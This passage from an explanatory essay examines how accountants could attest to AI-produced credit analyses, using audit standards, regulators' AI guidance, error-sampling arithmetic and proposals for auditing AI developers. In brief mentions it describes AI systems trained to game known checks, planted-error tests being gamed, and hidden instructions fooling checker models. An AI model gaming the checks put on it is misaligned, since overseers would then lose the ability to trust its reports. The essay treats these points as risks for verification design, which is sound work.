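- borrowings only: $240 million ÷ $80 million = 3.0;
- borrowings and leases: $300 million ÷ $80 million = 3.75;
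- borrowings minus cash, with the one-off costs added back to EBITDA: $200 million ÷ $96 million = 2.1.

If the bank does not lend to companies with a ratio above 3.5, the choice of formula determines whether the manufacturer gets the loan. Each formula is measurable, but the criteria are neutral only if nobody picked a formula to get the answer they wanted. Using the bank's manual prevents that kind of choice, but the analyst can no longer adapt the ratio to an unusual company.

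No practitioner could establish that a system's sources are complete, because there is no limit to what might be relevant. If the criteria specify a list of filings and a search of named news databases on a given date, the practitioner can check the system's logs to see whether it retrieved everything specified. But a retrieved document may not have influenced the analysis, and the list may omit relevant sources. A list of company filings would have left out the Financial Times articles about Wirecard, and no public search would have found the tip that EY received from India.

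The claim about reasoning fails ICAEW's test because two good analysts could read the same facts and reach different conclusions. If the manufacturer sells 40% of its output to one customer whose contract runs for two more years, one analyst might call the risk moderate and another severe. A practitioner can check that the 40% is correct, that the analysis cites the contract accurately, and that it discusses the risk. The rewritten claim does not cover whether "moderate" is the right rating, which is the judgment the committee most needs.

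The bank could instead ask two experts to grade the reasoning and treat their agreement as evidence that it is sound. But if each expert passes 95% of analyses, they will agree about 90% of the time even if they grade at random. The bank would need to test them on analyses with known flaws before relying on their agreement.

The recommendation is harder still to attest, because the result of one loan is weak evidence of whether the advice was good. A bank that follows reckless advice and lends to a borrower with a 10% chance of default will still be repaid nine times out of ten. A practitioner can check that the recommendation follows the bank's written rules, but that check doesn't show the committee whether the rules are good.

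The bank could also ask for an attestation of the system's record. Suppose the system gave 400 borrowers a 2% chance of default within a year, and nine defaulted. This is close to the expected eight, but it is also consistent with a true default rate of anywhere from about 1% to 4%. The record measures real outcomes, but for other borrowers and possibly an older version of the system.

Accountants attest to some uncertain judgments. When American practitioners examine a financial forecast, they give an opinion on whether the assumptions provide a reasonable basis for the forecast, and warn that actual results will probably differ. A similar opinion on the assumptions in a credit analysis seems possible, but practitioners would first need detailed guidance on what counts as a reasonable basis, as they have for forecasts.

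Rewriting the claims also creates an expectation gap. The practitioner's report may cover only figures, ratios, documents and rules, but it will be attached to an analysis that recommends the loan. The AICPA's guide warns that readers may think a report on selected items covers more than it does, and that a client may have chosen those items because it expected them to pass.

### Do existing criteria measure outcomes or processes?

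A bank might want to use an existing framework instead of writing its own criteria. It would need to know whether the framework measures outcomes, such as the share of correct figures, or processes, such as whether someone checks the figures before publication.

| Framework | What a practitioner or auditor examines | Outcome or process |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Services Criteria | A service provider's controls over its systems and data | Process |
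| ISSA 5000 | A sustainability report, using separate reporting criteria | Either, depending on those criteria |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI systems | Process |
| New York City's bias-audit rule | How often hiring software selects people from different groups | Outcome, but with no pass mark |

The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023) covers controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Practitioners use these criteria to evaluate whether controls are well designed and work in practice, according to an appendix published by the Department of Labor (2022). An AI provider could therefore get a clean report for protecting a bank's data well, even if its system often misjudges borrowers.

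The IAASB issued ISSA 5000 in November 2024 to tell practitioners how to check sustainability reports. XRB, New Zealand's reporting standards board, describes how practitioners measure the reports against separate "applicable criteria". ISSA 5000 is not itself a set of criteria, although people often discuss it alongside them. The criteria determine whether the practitioner checks an outcome, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted, or a process, such as how often the directors discuss climate risk.

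ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to set policies for its AI systems, assess their risks and effects, assign responsibilities, and review how well these measures work. It follows the model of earlier management system standards, including ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. ICAEW considers ISO/IEC 27001 alone unsuitable as criteria for assurance, and recommends turning it into control objectives specific to the organisation. The same advice probably applies to ISO/IEC 42001. A certificate under it might show that a company reviews its AI system's errors every quarter, but not that the errors are rare.

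New York City's rule comes closest to measuring an outcome. Since July 2023, the city has required employers that screen candidates with certain software to have an independent auditor test it for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. If the software selects 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the auditor divides 42% by 60% and reports an impact ratio of 0.70 for women, as would any competent auditor with the same data.

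The city does not set an acceptable ratio. Under a rule of thumb in the 1978 federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and still comply with the city's audit requirement. The ratio also does not measure whether the software picks good employees, since software that chose candidates by coin toss would score close to 1.

### Many audit methods, few shared criteria

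Researchers have proposed many other ways to audit AI systems. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) analyses 58 documents, selected from 4,259 screened, on audits of how an AI system's parts work with one another, with other systems or with the people who use them. It counts more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities that the audits claimed to assess. The most common quality was technical performance (69% of the documents), followed by transparency (57%) and accountability (48%). The average document covered seven qualities, and one covered 18.

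Some of these qualities overlap. One framework uses "trust" as a heading for fairness, autonomy, transparency, reliability, safety and security. To attest that a system is trustworthy in this sense, an auditor would need to know how to measure each quality and how to judge a system that is secure but unfair. Davis and colleagues also criticise audits that treat a model's accuracy as a finding about the whole system. In the bank's case, a model might read balance sheets accurately while the software around it supplies last year's filing.

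The count of 28 probably overstates the disagreement, because it includes case studies, mobile applications and software plug-ins as well as audit frameworks. The researchers also left out standards from ISO and IEEE, an engineering association, which are among the most likely places to find agreed criteria. They searched in November 2024, and only three of the 58 documents concerned finance. Still, about two thirds of the documents proposed or discussed an approach rather than applying an existing one, so there is little experience to show which approaches give consistent results.

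Neither the AICPA nor the IAASB has a separate attestation standard for AI. Practitioners can attest to claims about AI under the general standards, provided they find suitable criteria. The AICPA's standards for particular subjects cover forecasts, pro forma figures, legal compliance and service providers' controls. In February 2026 the AICPA proposed revising AT-C 105 and adding two standards, both on sustainability. Its *Summary of comments on proposed SSAEs on attest and sustainability* (2026) lists 23 responses to the proposal. If adopted, the changes will apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 June 2029, according to RSM's *AICPA exposes drafts on sustainability and other attestation standards*.

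American practitioners can also perform a direct examination, in which they measure the subject themselves instead of checking the client's measurement. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) predicted that this would help with new subjects that clients lack the expertise to measure. A bank could hire a practitioner to test an AI-produced analysis this way, but the bank would still have to accept responsibility for the analysis, and the practitioner would still need suitable criteria.

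### Reporting findings without a conclusion

If nobody can agree on what makes an analysis sound, a practitioner can offer agreed-upon procedures instead. The client and the practitioner agree on specific checks, and the practitioner performs them and reports the findings without giving an opinion. The IAASB does not count this as assurance, but the American standards treat it as an attestation engagement.

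For the credit analysis, the report might contain these findings:

- The practitioner compared 84 cited figures with the filings, and 81 matched.
- One of the other three gave borrowings as $24 million instead of $240 million.
- The practitioner recomputed 12 ratios with the bank's formulas, and 11 matched the analysis.
- The ratio of borrowings to EBITDA was 0.3 in the analysis but should have been 3.0.
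- The practitioner read 30 cited news articles, and two did not support the statement that cited them.

A lending committee would see at once from this list that the error in borrowings mattered, and it could ask for a new analysis. The practitioner would not have to decide how many errors make an analysis unreliable, or pretend to know whether the reasoning was good.

The committee has to make those decisions itself, however, and may not know which important checks are missing. Whoever commissions the report could also leave out checks that the analysis would fail. The procedures also have to be precise. "Compare each figure with the cited page" is a procedure, but "review the reasoning" is not, because two practitioners would do different things and report different findings.

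### Should practitioners wait for better criteria?

Some criteria improved because people used them before they were ready. In the 1930s, American auditors gave opinions on whether accounts followed accepted accounting principles before many of those principles had been written down. Practitioners also gave assurance on sustainability reports for years without a dedicated international standard. The Kenyan accountants' institute ICPAK's *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025) says the lack of specific guidance led to inconsistent practice, and that the IAASB tested ISSA 5000 in the field while developing it. South Africa's audit regulator, IRBA, had already published guidance on choosing suitable criteria in *SAAEPS 1* (2018). If practitioners had waited for perfect criteria, standard-setters would have had much less experience to learn from.

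The objection is that a signature can make a weak check look strong, and the harm depends on how readers react. Suppose 10 of a bank's AI-produced analyses are badly wrong, and the lending committee, reading carefully, would catch six. An attested check of the figures catches two of the 10. If the committee reads the other eight just as carefully, it catches about five more, for a total of about seven, and the bank is better off. But if the signature reassures the committee so much that it catches only 40% of the eight, the total falls to about five, and the bank would have done better without the check. The check leaves the bank worse off if the committee's success rate drops from 60% to below 50%.

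Precise criteria can also encourage people to meet the letter of a rule without serving its purpose. Enron's accountants designed deals that met the 3% rule on paper while Enron kept the risk. An AI developer that knows which checks a practitioner will run could train its system to cite every figure correctly without improving its judgments.

For AI-produced analyses, it seems sensible to start with agreed-upon procedures and attest only to narrow claims about figures and ratios. A list of findings is less likely than a clean opinion to be mistaken for approval of the whole analysis, though this has not been shown for lending committees. Banks could then compare the findings with loan outcomes to learn which errors predict losses. That would take years, because most borrowers repay.

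Better criteria would not be enough on their own. Gujarat's environmental auditors had excellent criteria, numerical legal limits that any engineer could check, but many still reported false readings under the old system.

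## Signing for analyses produced by AI, 2023 to 2026

A signature on an AI-produced analysis needs clear criteria, sound evidence and a signer with a reason to be honest. Audit firms faced the evidence problem first, in their own work. They now use AI to search ledgers for unusual entries, extract clauses from contracts and draft working papers, and the partner who signs the opinion has to decide how much to trust the results.

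### When AI output counts as audit evidence

The PCAOB has not written a separate auditing standard for AI. Its closest rules are amendments on "technology-assisted analysis" (the use of software to analyse electronic records). It proposed them in June 2023 and adopted them a year later. They apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so most companies will first be affected in their 2026 accounts. In the SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024), the PCAOB explained that the amendments do not specifically address AI or how a firm decides that a tool is fit to use. But an auditor who uses an AI tool to analyse a client's records must still comply with them.

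Three of the requirements matter most here:

- If the software picks out items during a detailed test, the auditor has to investigate them.
- If the auditor uses one procedure for two purposes, it must achieve both. A scan of all sales may show which ones look risky without showing that the rest are real.
- If the company passes on electronic information from outsiders, such as cash receipts or purchase orders, the auditor must test whether the company changed it, or test the company's controls over it.

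In July, CAQ (2025) told the PCAOB that its member firms still had questions about the last rule, paragraph .10A of the standard on audit evidence, and that some doubted they could comply. The PCAOB replied in September with its *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025). The test can reveal that a company edited a purchase order, but not that somebody forged the order before the company received it, as the conspirators did at McKesson & Robbins.

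According to the *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), Britain's audit regulator, an auditor who relies on AI output as evidence must judge the quantity and quality of that evidence as well as the tool's reliability. The output may be wrong, for example because the model made up a fact or left one out, or the auditor may misread correct output. In one of the FRC's examples, a tool searches contracts for leases and summarises what it finds. The auditor mistakes this for a summary of the whole contracts and overlooks a clause that obliges the company to pay for something else. The firm's methodology may also treat the output as stronger evidence than it is, since a tool that covers every transaction may provide less evidence about each one than an ordinary test of a sample.

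The FRC accepts that a tool may sometimes fail, as long as the audit is safer overall. For example, a traditional sample might miss a certain misstatement 10% of the time. An AI tool that reads every transaction might miss it 2% of the time when working properly, but malfunction and find nothing in 5% of audits. The tool would then miss the misstatement in 5% + 95% × 2% = 6.9% of cases, which is still better than the sample. If it malfunctioned more than about 8% of the time, the sample would be better. To use this argument honestly, a firm has to know roughly how often its tools fail on real audits.

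### What the largest firms knew about their tools

The six largest British audit firms all tested their automated tools before releasing them, but none formally measured how the tools affected audit quality afterwards, according to their 2024 answers to the FRC for its *Thematic Review* (2025). They mostly monitored how many teams used the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences.

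Firms normally retested a tool only if someone had changed it, and generally relied on the person responsible for the tool to notice the change. One firm retested every tool at least every three years. Some older tools had never been formally certified. Only two firms listed a tool's limitations on the certification form, while the others left this to training material. The firms conceded that their procedures might not cover the additional risks of AI, and planned to revise those procedures.

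Most of the tools in the review did ordinary data analysis, the firms used generative AI mainly for assistants such as chatbots, and their practices may have improved since then. These facts make the review less damning, but the firms were still adopting tools faster than they were learning whether the tools helped.

Alongside the review, the FRC published guidance on what auditors should record about AI tools. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) suggests that the audit file should normally include the version of the tool and model, along with the data or prompts the team entered. When a supplier updates its software continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it makes sure the tool is still suitable. The team can record less if it checks every output against the cited source, because the conclusion then does not depend on the tool.

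The FRC also describes a hypothetical audit of a retailer where a tool flags some accounting entries because their amounts are unusual for their description and time of day. The auditors find that these amounts are correct. They then check similar entries that the tool did not flag and find that the company described those wrongly, which they would have missed if they had checked only the flagged entries.

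### What regulators added in 2026

The FRC's 2026 guidance covers generative AI and "agentic" systems, which carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy. The FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) describes the guidance as the first of its kind from any audit regulator. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that in October the AICPA published a practice aid, which advises auditors to find out early how much a client relies on AI in its financial reporting.

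Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) describes two steps by the IAASB. In August it proposed revisions to three international standards, including a change to the definition of audit evidence. In November it issued the first of four guides on AI tools, which adds no requirements. The other three guides should follow during 2027.

The PCAOB was still deciding what to do. AI was near the top of the list in dozens of letters about the board's priorities, according to Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026). Audit firms supported an AI task force but warned against AI-specific standards while the technology is changing so fast (Going Concern's *Firms (and Some Guy Obsessed With China) Have Weighed in*). While the PCAOB waits, each firm sets its own standard, as a former head of the Institute of Internal Auditors pointed out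 in Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB unveils draft strategic plan for 2026-2030, seeks public feedback*. He added that regulators should ask whether AI improves audits rather than whether firms use more of it. The FRC's review suggests that in 2024 the firms could not have said whether AI improved their audits.

### Outside evidence and recomputation

A bank's lending committee reading an AI-produced credit analysis is in much the same position as a shareholder reading a company's accounts. The audit failures suggest five rules for anyone who checks the analysis for the committee, and some are easier to follow when checking an AI's work than when auditing accounts.

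EY broke the rule of getting evidence from outside the company when it audited Wirecard, and that rule applies almost unchanged to AI. A system's citations and its explanation of its reasoning are claims by the producer, like a finance director's statement of a bank balance. The checker should download the borrower's filing from the regulator rather than rely on the passage that the system quotes. Although the system has no financial stake in the loan, the loan officer who writes its instructions may have a bonus that depends on it.

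Logs need the same caution. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the British computer scientists Mohamed Chahine Ghanem and Baidaa Al-Bander propose grading evidence by who could have altered it. They rank the system's own account as the weakest evidence and a log that its provider controls as only a little better. They also warn that an authentic record may be incomplete. In one set of measurements they cite, 74 of a program's recordings of web pages stopped at exactly the program's size limit, so each was a genuine record of only the first part of a page. Similarly, a log could prove that a system opened a 300-page filing even though the system had read only the first 100 pages.

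Recomputing the work is easier when checking an AI analysis than in an ordinary audit. An auditor cannot rerun a company's year, but a checker can compare all 84 figures in a credit analysis with the filings, recalculate every ratio and run the system again on the same documents, all without sampling. The producer can make checking easier by recording where each figure came from. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontiers in FinTech*, describe a system that stores the document, page and position of every figure it extracts, and raises an alert when a report and a spreadsheet disagree by more than a set percentage. This would catch many copying errors, but not a false figure that the borrower had put in both documents.

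Rerunning an analysis can also be falsely reassuring. A system that recommends the loan in 98 of 100 runs may have misread the lease in the same way all 98 times.

### Why 60 clean checks may be worth only 11

The bank cannot judge how good the system's other analyses are by checking one in full. It needs a sample, and the sampling calculation for invoices assumed that errors occur independently. Under that assumption, if all 60 figures in a sample are correct, the bank can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%.

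AI errors may come in clusters. The figures a system takes from one filing may be all correct or all wrong, because a single mistake, such as reading thousands as millions, can affect every figure. If so, checking a tenth figure from a filing after nine have proved correct adds little evidence.

Suppose that the 60 figures came from six filings, ten from each, and that errors within a filing have a correlation of 0.5. (At 0 they would be independent, and at 1 the ten figures would always be right or wrong together.) The standard correction, which Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow from survey sampling, is

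effective number of checks = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

This gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 1.8 independent checks for each filing. The six filings therefore count as about 11 independent checks, and 11 clean checks support only the claim that the error rate is below about 24%.

| Figures checked | Worth in independent checks | Error rate probably below |
|---|---|---|
| 60, each from a different filing | 60 | 5% |
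| 60, ten from each of 6 filings | 11 | 24% |
| 6,000, a thousand from each of 6 filings | 12 | 22% |
| 330, ten from each of 33 filings | 60 | 5% |

The bank needs more filings, preferably from different industries and in different formats, because checking a hundred times as many figures from the same six filings hardly helps.

The 24% is a rough figure because the correction gives only an approximate sample size. The exact limit depends on how the errors cluster. Two simple patterns with the same correlation give limits of about 11% and 16%, both still more than twice the original 5%.

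The bank also cannot learn the correlation between errors from a clean sample, because 60 correct figures don't show whether errors would have come singly or in groups. It has to estimate the correlation from errors found in other analyses. Until it has done so, a checker who reports "60 figures tested, no errors" should also report how many filings the figures came from.

### When the checker and the producer share a model

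Banks will be tempted to use another AI system as the checker. The FRC sees some merit in this, because one language model may catch what another missed, and even the same model can usefully review its own output if the prompt gives it a different task. Ghanem and Al-Bander are more sceptical about checkers that share a model with the system they check. Such a checker may miss the same errors and be vulnerable to the same hidden instructions in a document.

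They can both be right, because a second reading can catch errors the model overlooked by chance, but not errors it cannot recognise. For example, a model might be unable to recognise 5% of the errors in its analyses and, on each reading, overlook 10% of the others by chance.

| Checkers | Share of errors missed |
|---|---|
| One copy of the model | 14.5% |
| Three copies | 5.1% |
| One hundred copies | 5.0% |
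| Three copies and a person who independently misses 20% | 1.0% |

The person in the last row is a worse checker than a single copy of the model, but helps far more than the other 97 copies would.

Buying the checker from a different AI company helps, though perhaps less than hoped. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study of nine AI judges from seven families of models, whose verdicts together were worth about two independent votes. By the formula above, that is a correlation of about 0.44. Models from different companies may learn from much of the same text, and some documents are hard for any reader.

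Auditors' rules on independence deal with money and personal relationships, and would not stop an independent firm from using the same model as its client. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want to grade independence from 0 to 3 in three respects. Two of the scales are these:

| Grade | Who controls the checker | What the evidence can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The producer checks its own work | Nothing, since it is the system's own account |
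| 1 | Another team under the same management | Changes by the system, but not by its provider |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the producer pays | Later changes by anyone |
| 3 | An organisation that someone else appoints and pays, with a right of access | Fabrication from the start |

The third scale measures how much technology the checker shares with the system, including the model, its training data and its safety filters. A checker running the same model scores 0, and a person who redoes the check by hand scores 3.

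The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An outside firm that checks a bank's analyses with the bank's own model would therefore get a 0, however careful its staff were. On the first scale, an ordinary company audit gets a 2 because the company pays the auditor, while the reformed system in Gujarat would probably have received a 3.

Taking the lowest grade stops a firm from hiding a serious weakness behind two good scores. But it gives the same 0 to a firm with one weakness and a firm with three, so a report should show all three grades. The proposal is also largely untested. By its calculation, a conventional internal audit of an AI system would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. That figure was not measured in real audits, and it depends on the assumption that a checker from the same family of models shares 90% of the system's misses.

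### Who chooses, tests and pays the checker

The third rule is to stop the producer from choosing or pressuring the checker. A company can threaten to replace its auditor only once a year or so, but a loan officer could try several AI checkers in an afternoon and keep the one that approves the analysis. If a bad analysis has a 20% chance of passing each independent check, it has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. The bank can prevent this by fixing the checker in advance and recording every attempt.

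The payment remedies tried in Gujarat should be easier to apply to analyses produced by AI. A listed company's thousands of shareholders cannot easily hire an auditor together, which is one reason the company does it for them, but a lending committee about to risk $50 million can hire its own checker or pick one at random from a list. If the analysis comes from an outside research firm, the committee should not let that firm supply the checker.

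A checker of AI analyses is also easier to test than an audit firm. A regulator can hardly create a false company for a firm to audit, so it has to wait for failures or read the firm's files. A bank can take 20 sound analyses, put a serious error in each, and mix them in with the real ones. If the checker finds 18, it probably catches between 68% and 99% of such errors. The test works only if the checker cannot recognise the planted analyses. KPMG's partners improved their inspection results by finding out which files the inspectors would read, and a supplier that knew the planted errors could similarly adjust its software to find them.

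The hardest rule to apply is that the signer should bear a loss. An AI model has no licence, savings or career to lose, so a person or firm has to sign. Accountants lose clients and sometimes their licences over bad audits, and they seem to become more cautious when they face more liability. But an AI system can produce hundreds of analyses a day, more than one person can read carefully before signing.

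Full liability would also make signatures expensive. If one in 10,000 signed analyses contains an error that costs a lender $20 million, a fully liable signer has to charge at least $2,000 per signature to cover the losses. A bank might pay that for a $50 million loan, but not for a $50,000 one. Signers will therefore probably cap their liability or sign only for narrow claims. A narrow claim with a real penalty seems better to me than a broad one with none, because a firm that promises that all cited figures match the filings, and pays if they don't, has a good reason to check them.

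### How a model update can date an opinion

An opinion on one finished analysis stays true even if the bank later changes its model. Figures that matched the latest filings on 3 March still match those filings. An opinion on the system that produced the analysis can become outdated, because the supplier may replace the model a week later. Even an update that makes a system better on average can make it worse at reading one type of document.

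An opinion on a system should name the version of the model, its instructions, the sources it could search and the date of the tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that findings expire automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds. It suggests combining occasional thorough reviews of what changes slowly, such as management, with automatic monitoring of what changes quickly, and conducting a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

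This resembles the going-concern warnings and quarterly reviews of ordinary auditing, but on a much shorter timescale. It also takes more than a good policy. The British firms' policies generally called for retesting a tool after a change, but the firms were weak at noticing changes. A bank that gets its model over the internet may not know that the supplier has altered it unless the contract requires the supplier to tell the bank.

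### Assurance about an AI developer

Brundage and his colleagues write mainly about a different subject, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. They want independent auditors with access to confidential information to check these companies' claims about safety and security. The auditors would look at four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, including systems it uses only internally and how its managers make safety decisions.

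The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how deeply the auditors looked and how much they had to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Can auditors do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, it is the best current practice |
| 2 | More about risks across the company, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | Proposed as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
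| 3 | Still more about the whole company, taking fewer assumptions for granted | No |
| 4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | No |

The levels do not correspond to limited and reasonable assurance. Level 4 is meant to provide more assurance than a financial audit, because an auditor who gives reasonable assurance on a company's accounts has not ruled out deception, as Wirecard showed. At Level 1, the auditor relies on the company's information about as much as EY relied on Wirecard's board for evidence about the partner business, but is supposed to disclose that reliance in the report.

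Such a report does not assure a bank that a credit analysis is correct. A developer could protect its models well against theft, deal honestly with its auditors and reach Level 2, and its model could still write that the manufacturer had borrowed $24 million instead of $240 million. Nor could a bank tell from 84 correct figures whether the developer could stop someone from using its model in a cyberattack. The two kinds of assurance overlap a little, because the developer's auditors would examine unreliable performance among other risks, but they would not examine it for one bank's borrowers.

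### The case for an AI audit profession, and the case against

Brundage and his colleagues argue that publishing more information cannot replace audits. Developers have good reasons to keep some details secret, and outsiders would need expert help to interpret the rest. Developers usually negotiate access with each outside tester separately, and they can influence what the tester examines, when, and what it publishes. Governments may lack the staff to do all the auditing themselves. Audits would also benefit insurers, investors and customers, who now have to take most safety claims on trust.

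The proposal draws on the history of financial auditing. A body like the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, and standard contracts would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs with developers they had audited, and developers' staff would have to wait before joining their auditors. Accountants got most of these safeguards only after Enron. Some of the contributors work for organisations that test AI systems or want to insure them, so they could gain from the new profession, much as audit firms gain from laws that require audits.

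In September 2026, the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on AI development with President Trump (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has similar provisions but backs them with inspections and criminal penalties. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hires a weak auditor or dismisses a strict one faces no legal penalty under it.

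The main objection to the profession is that it would certify what nobody can check. Its supporters concede that Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now auditors could offer only conclusions that partly depend on trusting the developer, and they would have few agreed criteria to work with. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that even a perfectly independent audit of the wrong question produces only "well-attested irrelevance". Customers might see the signature and ignore the level, just as many shareholders have mistaken a clean opinion for a guarantee. A developer could then use the audit to win unearned trust, and legislators might think the problem was solved.

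A specialist AI audit firm might also have too little other business at stake to resist pressure from a client. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable models, so the firm might have five clients. In the earlier example, an auditor expected to gain $950,000 by giving in to one client. If the firm had only four other clients to lose, its expected loss from giving in would be just $200,000. A large accounting firm would have more to lose, but it might know less about AI and might also want to sell the developer other services.

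Supporters can reply that without audits, the public would have to rely on AI developers' own statements. That is a good argument for starting with Level 1, provided the auditor states next to the conclusion that the work could not rule out deception. It is a weaker argument for requiring that audit before AI can be sold to hospitals or armies, because buyers may treat a pass as proof of safety.

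The objection is much weaker when applied to checking a single analysis, because anyone with the borrower's filings can check the figures. Banks could begin with these checks, using checkers they choose themselves. If they planted errors, they would learn within months how often the checkers missed them.
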